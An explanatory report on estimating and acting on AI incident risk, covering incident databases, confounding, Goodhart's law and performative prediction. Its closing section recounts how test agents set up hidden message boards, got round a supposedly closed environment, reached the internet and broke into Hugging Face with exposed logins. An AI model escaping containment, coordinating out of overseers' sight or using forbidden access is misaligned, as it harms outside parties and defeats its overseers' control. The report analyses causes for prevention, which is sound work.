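| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
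| Rare and mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and minor |

The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the DMV's reports over a period they give as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74 months. The database contained zero to four incidents per month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions in a month.

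The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Late news coverage didn't explain the mismatch. Shifting the news series by two months raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

The phases hardly matched either. The news series and the DMV series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from 46 months in which the database had no incidents, because the DMV series never entered the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months, the two series still agreed only about a third of the time.

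The suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise shows how misleading news reports can be. Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its collisions in the DMV's records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But incidents in the database rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. A regulator who relied on the news could have concluded that the danger was growing when Cruise's cars were no longer operating.

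The database may still be useful for finding serious harm despite these results, because journalists select the events they think matter, while the DMV's figures include every collision, however minor. The 75 incidents also include a few outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, so the two sources partly cover different cars. But the comparison does rule out using monthly news counts to track how often self-driving cars crash.

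Mileage gives a rough estimate of hazard per use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the incidents stem from growth in driving rather than growing danger.

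However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, random variation would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone. The data therefore don't establish whether the cars were getting safer.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more from the same news reports than statistical models can. To show this, they read the reports and looked for changes in who was operating where. They identified three main turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023.

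The readers already knew the industry's history, so the test was not blind. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so their reading could reveal changes in exposure but not in hazard. A better test would give the reports to independent experts and compare their conclusions with mandatory data the experts hadn't seen.

### Delay and selection

Reports often arrive late, which makes recent months look safer than they were. The average delay for the vehicle incidents was 170 days. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of only one day, and 97.7% of the reports arrived within four months.

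Analysts can correct for reporting delays by "nowcasting", or using past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If people have usually reported a fifth of a month's incidents by the time the month ends, analysts with two reports at that point would estimate about ten incidents. The correction is largest and least reliable for the latest month, so Abraham and colleagues never multiplied a deepfake count by more than five. Without a correction, ranking systems by incidents makes new ones look safer than they are, because reports about their failures have had less time to arrive.

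Some incidents never enter a database. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built an incident dataset from hundreds of millions of news records in several languages, in part because evidence is scattered and many existing tools work best in English. Their software keeps an article as an incident only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. These details help the software recognise when several articles describe the same event. But the rule excludes vague accounts, such as a story about job applicants who don't know what software rejected them.

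A regulator's choices can affect what people report later. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated supervisors with more reports than they could handle. Handling the highest-priority reports first addressed severe risks better, especially those that experts had identified. But it could also neglect problems that ordinary users reported and discourage those users from reporting more. The resulting data would make those problems look rarer than they were.

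### Deepfakes and the choice of denominator

Nobody measures the use of deepfake tools the way California measures miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used a proxy. They counted the GitHub stars of eight open-source tools for faking faces and voices, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to represent media attention. From these measures they predicted the number of incidents each month and looked for lasting changes in the gap between predicted and actual numbers.

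The main change across the 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 was a rise in adjusted risk in March 2022. The risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the remaining 43 months. Raw incident counts didn't surge until 2023, and averaged less than one a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month from then on.

The finding that deepfake incidents rose from a low level to a persistently higher one held up when the researchers varied their assumptions. The date of the change is less certain, since some of these checks put it in September 2021 or February 2022. The proposed explanation is even less certain. Abraham and colleagues link the change to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they attribute a viral surge in 2023 to Roop.

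The measure of exposure is the weakest part of the analysis. Röttger and colleagues reject both GitHub stars and search volume as measures of a model's use, and the same objection applies here. A programmer can star a tool without running it, and a fraudster can use a paid service that isn't on GitHub.

The result can depend on the choice of denominator. From February to September 2025, the database added 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet in a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months was almost exactly average, because the exposure measure used as the denominator had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had really become less risky or the denominator had simply grown faster than the incidents.

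### Usage and incidents across frontier AI

Trout and colleagues tried something similar for the most advanced AI systems as a whole. They combined four measures of incidents into one index: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's content-moderation figures, and Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material. Their second index combined Gemini and ChatGPT user numbers, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (word fragments) that models processed, and companies' spending on model APIs.

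Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold (roughly 100% a year) while the usage index grew 19-fold (roughly 350% a year), so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues suggest that the technology has become more reliable and that people have learned where it works.

The number of reported incidents is h × E × p, so dividing by exposure leaves h × p, the hazard multiplied by the chance that an incident is reported. An 80% fall in this ratio could mean that AI became five times safer, that people became five times less likely to report each incident, or some mixture of the two. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing because AI failures are no longer news.

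The size of the fall also depends heavily on which measures go into the ratio:

| Incidents | Usage | Ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All four measures | All five measures | 19.6% of its 2023 level |
| AI Incident Database entries | Companies' spending on model APIs | 8.7% of its 2023 level |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on model APIs | 12.1% of its 2023 level |
| OpenAI's content-moderation figures | Daily ChatGPT messages | 87.5% of its 2024 level |

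The OpenAI comparison is the only one in which both measures come from the same company. Its ratio fell by 12.5% in a year, compared with an average of 56% a year for the overall ratio. Neither figure is clearly better. OpenAI may have become more efficient at finding violations, which would hide an improvement in safety.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their index. It has only three annual data points, and some of the 2023 figures are missing. It combines actual harm, misuse that companies stopped, and allegations that no court has tested. Most of the usage measures concern consumers, although the study is mainly about businesses, which have reasons to hide their failures. Newer models also process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates the measure of usage.

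They tested the result by leaving out one or two measures at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the two AI companies' own figures, which are incomplete for 2023. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single measure, but the tests can't correct for a bias that affects most of the measures, such as declining interest in ordinary failures.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which built the index and presumably stands to gain if insurers come to see AI agents as a risk they can cover. This doesn't invalidate the numbers, and the study also reports bad news for insurers, since the largest losses appear to be growing. A notable case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, while by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

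Total harm can grow while the rate falls. In Trout and colleagues' figures, reported incidents almost quadrupled in two years while the ratio fell by 80%. If the average incident also became more serious, total harm grew faster than the number of incidents.

The raw incident count is the right number for some purposes. A regulator planning how many staff to hire, for example, needs to know how many reports will arrive, whatever the reason. Cebrian and colleagues projected the OECD's monthly count, which rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. Their scenarios for 2030 range from more than 2,500 a month to fewer than today. They didn't adjust for usage or reporting, so the projections can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

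### Regression to the mean

Suppose a regulator has reliable incident counts and all developers have the same exposure. A developer with a very bad year will still probably have fewer incidents the next year, even if it changes nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose each developer has its own underlying rate of incidents, and these rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate parameter 2. The rates then have a mean of 4/2 = 2 incidents a year and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer's actual number of incidents also varies by chance from year to year, following a Poisson distribution with that developer's rate as its mean.

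One developer has eight incidents this year. The expected number next year is

(4 + 8) / (2 + 1) = 4

The formula treats what the regulator knows about developers in general as if it were earlier data on this one: four incidents in two years. Adding eight incidents in one more year makes 12 in three years, or four a year. The same calculation for other developers gives:

| Incidents this year | Expected incidents next year |
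|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 |

In this population, about nine developers in 1,000 would have eight or more incidents in a year. Most of them are riskier than average, but most have also been unlucky. Bad luck doesn't carry over to the next year, so they should expect fewer incidents then. Developers with no incidents have mostly been lucky and should expect more next year.

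This makes useless remedies look effective. If the regulator orders the developer with eight incidents to retrain its staff, incidents will probably fall to around four, and everyone may credit the training with halving them. The right comparison is with the four incidents expected without training. A remedy that prevented a quarter of those would bring the number down to three, which would look like a fall of more than 60% from this year's eight.

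The record is still informative, since a developer with eight incidents should expect twice as many next year as the average developer. It deserves more weight when developers' underlying incident rates differ more. With shape 0.4 and rate 0.2, the average is still two incidents a year, but the standard deviation between developers is 3.2 instead of 1. A developer with eight incidents should then expect (0.4 + 8) / (0.2 + 1) = 7 next year, close to its recorded eight.

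A longer record also deserves more weight. In the original example, a developer with eight incidents in each of three years should expect (4 + 24) / (2 + 3) = 5.6 incidents in the fourth year.

The vehicle data contain a real example, although it covers a whole industry. The AI Incident Database had an estimated four self-driving incidents for February 2025, after correction for delay, and Abraham and colleagues' rules classified the month as "rapid expansion". But their forecasting model, fitted to the same data, predicted only 0.8 incidents for March. In that model, less than 5% of a month's excess over the expected number of incidents carries over into the next month's forecast.

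### Whether past incidents predict future ones

Some evidence suggests that types of incident persist. Deepfake incidents rose in 2022 and stayed at the higher level for more than three years, so anyone who predicted in 2023 that they would continue was right. By contrast, a month with many self-driving car incidents was a poor guide to the next month.

Neither result shows whether developers with more past incidents will have more in the future, which is what a regulator with a list of developers most needs to know. Abraham and colleagues didn't test this, and there seems to be no direct evidence on it. Past claims help car insurers predict which drivers will claim again, but past incidents may be a weaker guide for AI developers because AI systems change more from year to year than drivers do.

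A simple test of whether past incidents predict future ones could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose two developers have equally safe systems but one has ten times as many users. It will have about ten times as many incidents every year, so past incidents will seem to be a very good predictor. But the counts differ only because one developer is bigger, which the regulator could have learned from the number of users. Media attention has a similar effect, because journalists who covered a company's last failure are likely to notice the next one.

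To test whether a developer's past incidents improve predictions once its exposure is known, researchers would need each developer's incidents and usage in at least two periods, with the same reporting rules in both. The California data come closest, with 793 collision reports and each company's mileage. But most of the collisions involved two companies, Waymo and Cruise, and Cruise has stopped operating.

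A developer's incident record may be less informative for AI than in older industries. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, and they expect statistical models of past losses to lag behind. An incident from two years ago may have involved a model that nobody uses any more. But if the incident happened because the developer tests carelessly, replacing the model won't remove the cause.

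It is also unclear whether minor incidents help predict serious ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident may follow less serious ones, but they couldn't test this with their data. The available severity ratings concerned national security, so 72 of the 75 vehicle incidents counted as negligible or minor and none as severe, even though some of the crashes killed people.

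## Why a good predictor may be the wrong thing to change

Suppose a regulator's records show that deployments of high-compute models have three times as many incidents as deployments of low-compute ones. That is a good reason to examine the high-compute deployments first. But ordering their operators to switch to smaller models might not cut their incidents by two-thirds, because operators chose their own models, and those who chose large ones may differ in other ways that explain the incidents.

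### Observing X and setting X

Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for how often Y happens among cases where X has the value x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added a second expression, P(Y | do(X = x)), for how often Y would happen if someone set X to x in every case. Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that this second expression describes the same quantity as the potential outcomes introduced earlier. If the action is to set X to x, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) is the average of Y(1) over all deployments.

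Causal diagrams show when the two expressions differ. An arrow from A to B means that A may directly affect B, and a missing arrow is a claim that it doesn't. To represent an intervention on X, the analyst deletes every arrow pointing into X, fixes X at its new value and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. For example, a diagram might have one arrow, from an infection to a fever. Lowering the fever with a drug deletes that arrow, so the infection continues, whereas treating the infection leaves the arrow in place, so the fever goes away.

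Records of who had infections and fevers couldn't establish whether infections cause fevers or fevers cause infections. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that the data can't test. A larger sample makes the frequencies more precise, but it doesn't reduce the error from a wrong assumption about what causes what.

Some statisticians think people exaggerate the contrast between prediction and causation. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *causal inference i recommend the classical approach* (2019), calls a causal model a special case of a predictive one, in which the prediction is conditional on some treatment. That is reasonable, but the regulator still needs to know which prediction it has, because what happens to operators who choose small models can be very different from what would happen if everyone were ordered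 to use them.

### A worked example of confounding

Imagine 1,000 deployments, half on high-compute models and half on low-compute ones. Some deployments have broad permissions, such as write access to a company's databases. Incidents occur in 10% of deployments with broad permissions and 1% of the others, regardless of the model's compute.

| Group | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions | Incidents |
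|---|---|---|---|
| 500 high-compute | 400 | 100 | 40 + 1 = 41 |
| 500 low-compute | 100 | 400 | 10 + 4 = 14 |

The incident rate is 8.2% in the high-compute group and 2.8% in the low-compute group, so compute is a good risk indicator.

Suppose the reason is that operators with ambitious tasks tend to buy powerful models and also give them broad permissions. The diagram has arrows from task to compute, from task to permissions, and from permissions to incidents, but none from compute to incidents. The task is a confounder because it influences both the indicator (compute) and, through permissions, the incidents.

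To find the effect of setting compute, the analyst takes the incident rate at each level of permissions and weights it by how common that level is among all 1,000 deployments. Half have broad permissions, so

P(incident | do(high compute)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.055

The same calculation for low compute also gives 5.5%, so the effect is zero, even though the records show a difference of 5.4 percentage points.

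This adjustment works because permissions lie on the only route by which compute and incidents share a cause. Routes between X and Y that start with an arrow pointing into X are called "back-door paths". If a set of variables Z blocks all of them and includes nothing that X affects, then, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains, "doing" X and "seeing" X give the same answer among cases with the same Z. Here the regulator doesn't need to know the operators' tasks, only their permissions.

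If the regulator orders the high-compute group to switch to smaller models and nothing else changes, the group will still have 41 incidents. If it narrows their permissions instead, all 500 deployments will have a 1% risk and the group will have five incidents, 36 fewer.

Compute is still useful for finding the deployments that need this order. The high-compute group contains 400 of the 500 deployments with broad permissions, whereas a random sample of 500 deployments would contain about 250. If the regulator has no register of permissions but knows which model each operator uses, it should start with the high-compute group and ask those operators about permissions.

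### The same numbers with mediation

The table is equally consistent with operators giving a model broad permissions because it is capable enough to use them. Compute would then affect incidents through permissions, which would make permissions a mediator.

Under this diagram, the effect of switching to a smaller model depends on what operators then do with permissions. If they leave the permissions as they are, the high-compute group will still have 41 incidents. If they instead grant broad permissions only as often as other users of small models do, incidents will fall to 14. Compute therefore has a total effect of 27 incidents through permissions, even though it has no direct effect.

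An analyst who mistook permissions for a confounder and adjusted for them would miss those 27. Pearl points out that a mediator can pass the usual statistical test for a confounder, because it is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. The regulator would have to find out how operators set permissions, for example by asking whether they broadened access after upgrading to a better model.

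Ordering narrower permissions prevents 36 incidents under either diagram, as long as the permissions stay narrow. That makes it the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know which diagram is right.

### When compute does cause harm

So far, a deployment's risk has depended only on its permissions. Now suppose that compute also matters, because a more capable agent attempts bigger changes and so does more damage with the same access. With broad permissions, 10% of high-compute deployments and 5% of low-compute ones now have an incident. The risk with narrow permissions stays at 1%.

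The high-compute group still has 41 incidents, so data from that group alone would look the same as in the original example. But switching the group to smaller models now reduces its incidents to 400 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.01 = 21, so compute is a lever as well as an indicator.

It could also turn out that capable models find ways around narrow permissions. Suppose high-compute models cause incidents in 8% of deployments even when their permissions are narrow, while all the other risks are as in the original example. Neither lever then does much alone:

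| Assumption about compute | Incidents in the high-compute group now | Smaller models only | Narrower permissions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no direct effect | 41 | 41 | 5 | 5 |
| It doubles the risk when permissions are broad | 41 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| It lets models get around narrow permissions | 48 | 41 | 40 | 5 |

In the last row, narrowing permissions alone prevents eight incidents and switching models alone prevents seven, but doing both prevents 43. A regulator who tested each measure separately might wrongly abandon both.

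The example also counts every incident equally. If high-compute models caused no more incidents but much worse ones, reducing compute could be worthwhile even in the first row.

### Reverse causation and selection

An indicator can also be a consequence of incidents. Operators often add monitoring after something has gone wrong, so monitored deployments may have worse histories than unmonitored ones even if monitoring makes them safer. An analyst who took monitoring to be the cause of this difference would conclude that it makes deployments less safe.

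Monitoring also makes incidents more likely to be reported. Suppose 100 unmonitored coding agents cause 20 incidents a year, of which five are reported. With monitoring, the same agents would cause ten incidents, of which nine would be reported. Monitoring would halve the number of incidents but nearly double the number of reports. A regulator could reduce reports by removing the monitoring, but this would lead to ten more incidents a year.

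The way cases are selected into a dataset can create a correlation between unrelated factors. Pearl illustrates this with two coins. The coins are independent, but if we know that at least one landed tails and then learn that the first landed heads, we can be certain that the second landed tails. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

The same can happen in an incident database. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, half at famous developers and half at obscure ones, and 10% of each half are severe. Journalists cover every incident at a famous developer but only the severe ones at an obscure developer. The database then holds 500 incidents from famous developers, of which 50 are severe, and 50 from obscure developers, all severe. In the database, an incident at an obscure developer is ten times as likely to be severe, although fame and severity were unrelated among the original 1,000. Real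 coverage is less clear-cut, but Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database systematically under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones.

### Asthma patients and safeguarded models

A well-known case of a misleading risk indicator comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

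*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains that pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that took asthma as a sign of low risk would have sent these patients home, where their risk was much higher.

The records showed asthma patients' outcomes with intensive care, Y(1), but the hospital needed their outcomes without it, Y(0). Testing the rule on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, because asthma patients there also received intensive care.

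The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't inspect the networks to find out what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

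Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which they suspected had the same explanation. They proposed letting experts delete or redraw such terms. Setting the weight on asthma to zero removes an obvious error, but it only makes asthma patients look average. Estimating their actual risk at home requires medical knowledge or other data.

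The explanation rests on clinical judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk, qualifies the doctors' account with "probably" several times and includes another possible cause. People with asthma may pay closer attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Arriving at hospital earlier would lower their risk even without more intensive treatment, so the records alone can't show how much of the benefit came from intensive care.

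A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI model that has strong safeguards. Suppose a highly capable model would cause 40 incidents per million sessions without safeguards, but its developer's filters stop 95% of them, leaving two. A weaker model with no filters causes six. A score trained on these records would rate the capable model as safer, which is correct as long as the filters stay on. But if the regulator therefore exempted the developer from its safeguard requirements, and the developer dropped the filters to save money, the model's incident rate would rise 20-fold.

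Adding safeguards to the list of features helps only if some capable models lack them. Liu and colleagues call this condition overlap and list it among the standard conditions for estimating an effect. It requires that similar cases have some chance of receiving either decision. If every highly capable model has filters, the incident records contain no information about what such a model does without them. The developer or an evaluator would have to switch the filters off in a closed test environment to find out.

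### Goodhart's law

Even a correct diagram can become outdated once people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart is a form of regression to the mean and can occur without any bad behaviour. The measure M equals the true goal G plus random error, so the highest values of M tend to include large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to address, because statisticians can correct for the expected error.

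The correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values. Incident reports might fit this pattern if one viral story can produce hundreds of reports about a trivial failure. The systems at the very top of a ranking by reports would then be less dangerous than those slightly below.

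In extremal Goodhart, people push a measure beyond its observed range. Records might show that coding agents with one to ten confirmation prompts a day cause fewer accidents than those with none. An operator that raised the number to 500 would be relying on a pattern observed only at much lower numbers, and its staff would probably start clicking "confirm" without reading the prompts.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose careful developers publish detailed safety plans and have few incidents. If a law requires everyone to publish a detailed plan, careless developers can copy a careful developer's plan, and the regulator can no longer tell from the plans who is careful. If the regulator instead gets every developer to test carefully, the policy succeeds even though the plans also stop predicting incidents, because the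 remaining differences between plans have little to do with safety.

A similar problem arises in training AI models. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot's answers get longer without getting better.

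Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer who knows that a risk score includes the number of registered users could let everyone at a corporate customer share one account. Developers can also train a model in ways that keep it under a compute threshold.

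Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some of this distortion unavoidable. A regulator can reduce the damage by using several measures and replacing those that stop working, but shouldn't expect a score to stay as accurate as it was before anyone had a reason to change it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it affects what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that performativity is not just another name for Goodhart's law. One difference is that performativity can make a prediction more accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to watch it. Traffic forecasts can become less accurate when drivers act on them, because drivers crowd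 onto a road that was predicted to be clear.

A public forecast of AI incidents could be self-defeating in the same way. Suppose 10% of coding agents would have an incident if nobody published a forecast, and operators add safeguards in proportion to the risk they read about, so that

actual risk = 0.10 − 0.5 × predicted risk

A forecast of 10% would lead to an actual risk of 5%, so it would be wrong. If the forecaster learned from this and predicted 5% the next year, operators would relax and the risk would be 7.5%. A forecast of 6.7% would be accurate, because 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.067 is about 0.067.

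Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the general result to three economists in the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome lies within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will come true after publication. In the example, a forecaster who published last year's rate each time would approach 6.7%, with forecasts of 10%, 5%, 7.5%, 6.25% and so on. If operators reacted so strongly that each extra point of predicted risk removed more than a point of actual risk, the forecasts would swing further from the right answer every year. Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for machine-learning models in 2020, showing that repeated retraining is sure to settle on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the model's error measure is well behaved.

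But a false forecast can prevent more harm than an accurate one. In the example, 5% of agents have incidents after the false forecast of 10%, compared with 6.7% after the true one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable in such settings, however the predictions influence the data, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A regulator could hardly publish inflated forecasts for long, since operators would stop believing them, but it could judge its forecasts by the incidents that follow as well as by their accuracy.

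Accuracy can also mislead a regulator who uses a score privately. The score described at the start put six of the 30 future incidents in its top 20, a precision of 30%. If the regulator orders repairs to all 20 and only one then has an incident, precision falls to 5% because the repairs worked. An auditor who didn't know about the repairs might recommend scrapping the score.

The reverse error is worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are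 those it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model then distinguishes between the two groups even better than before.

An AI developer could make this mistake when assigning safety engineers. If it assigned them to the products with the best predicted records because it believed the others couldn't be fixed, the neglected products would get worse and the predictions would appear very accurate.

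A model is calibrated if, among cases it gives a 30% risk, 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, using a model for decisions has changed nothing if the model is calibrated both before and after. If 30% of the top 20 deployments still have incidents after the regulator has ordered repairs, the repairs probably didn't work.

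### What happens when reports bring penalties

Incident reports are especially easy to distort because developers often write them. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the psychologist Donald Campbell's law that using a social indicator to make decisions creates pressure to corrupt it. The law is a general observation about social policy and doesn't show how much AI developers would hide, but simple arithmetic shows why they might.

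Suppose a developer can prevent an incident for $50,000. If it lets the incident happen and reports it, it pays a $20,000 fine. If it conceals the incident, there is a 10% chance that the regulator finds out and fines it $100,000, so the expected cost is $10,000. A developer that cares only about money will conceal the incident. Reports will fall after the regulator introduces the fine, and the regulator may believe that the fine has made AI safer.

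More inspections could lead the developer to report the incident, but not to prevent it. If the chance of discovery rose to 30%, concealment would cost $30,000 on average, so the developer would report the incident and pay the $20,000 fine. It would spend $50,000 on prevention only if the fine and the expected cost of concealment both exceeded that amount.

Alternatively, the regulator could stop fining developers for incidents they report promptly and keep the penalty for concealment. Reporting would then cost developers less than concealment, and the regulator would get its data. Developers would need another reason to prevent incidents, such as having to compensate the people they harm. But compensation could bring back some of the incentive to conceal incidents, since a report may help a victim sue.

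A regulator can check whether a fall in reports reflects fewer incidents by comparing the reports with data the developer doesn't control, such as insurance claims or customer complaints. If reports halve after a new penalty but claims stay the same, developers are probably reporting fewer of their incidents.

### Indicators that survive being targeted

Some indicators, however, keep working after people respond to them. If a risk score counts write access to production databases, an operator can improve its score by removing that access. A regulator would want this response, because the agent can then no longer use the access to delete a database.

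*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally defines this difference. A response to a score is improvement if it changes the outcome, and gaming if it changes only the score. The paper's example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions won't make anyone better. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

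They also prove that designing a score that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which factors cause which, so a regulator can't avoid the causal question by designing a cleverer score.

However, a score can sometimes encourage improvement even if it uses only a consequence of safety. Suppose careful testing makes a system safer, and a safer system does better in an audit. Developers who want a good audit result will make their systems safer if the easiest way to get one includes careful testing, but not if they can buy the audit questions in advance. Miller and colleagues show that whether a score encourages improvement depends on how hard each option is, as well as on the causal diagram.

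Even a score based on a true causal lever must measure that lever accurately. An operator could declare that its agent has no write access but leave a password that grants it in a file the agent can read. The declared permissions would then stop predicting incidents, even though the agent's actual permissions would still affect them just as much. Inspectors would have to test what the agent can do.

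Developers' responses can also help a regulator learn which indicators are levers. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know which features affect the outcome and finds out by watching people change them. Suppose a regulator gave credit for both confirmation steps and staff training courses. If incidents fell among operators who added confirmation steps but not among those who only bought courses, that would be some evidence that confirmation steps reduce incidents, and stronger evidence if the two groups had been alike beforehand.

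## How the causes of AI incidents are identified

A risk score doesn't show what to change, so investigators usually look for causes by studying a single incident in detail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were running in a test environment that OpenAI believed was closed. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts, so the public knows more about this incident than about most.

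### One incident, step by step

An investigation starts with a timeline, which should cover what people knew at each point as well as what happened. This one follows the technical report from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent gets a task that depends on files it can't reach. It tries and fails to get online through an internal service that supplies software |
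| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in that service, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | By now some agents have reached the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices the message board and some of the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
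| 4–6 July | The service crashes. OpenAI takes it offline, blocks the weak points it has found and stops giving new agents a shared login |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume. A day later, agents set up a new message board and get online through a different weak point |
| 10–13 July | Agents find logins that Hugging Face users had exposed online and use them to break into the company's systems |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces it to its agents, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

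The next step is to list the contributing factors, meaning anything that made the attack more likely or more damaging. OpenAI gave some agents tasks they couldn't complete honestly, and let agents that should have worked separately share a service and a login. It had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Hugging Face's software had flaws, and its users had left logins in public view.

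Investigators then apply the but-for test to each factor, asking whether the attack would have happened without it. They can't observe what would have happened without the factor, so they have to argue for an answer, in this case from the timeline. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the weak points it knew about, and the agents found another within days. The attack happened without the original weak points, so they fail the but-for test.

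The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to judge. If OpenAI had stopped the test for good, this attack would almost certainly not have happened. But if it had paused the test for a week to fix what it found, the attack might still have happened, since OpenAI did roughly that in July. Whether the decision caused the attack depends on which alternative it is compared with, just as a treatment effect depends on the exact action.

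According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board ran on a model that was in training while the first board was open. If that training taught the model to look for such channels, acting earlier, in May, would have removed a cause that was still present in July. OpenAI could check this by retraining a copy of the model without the first message board and repeating the test.

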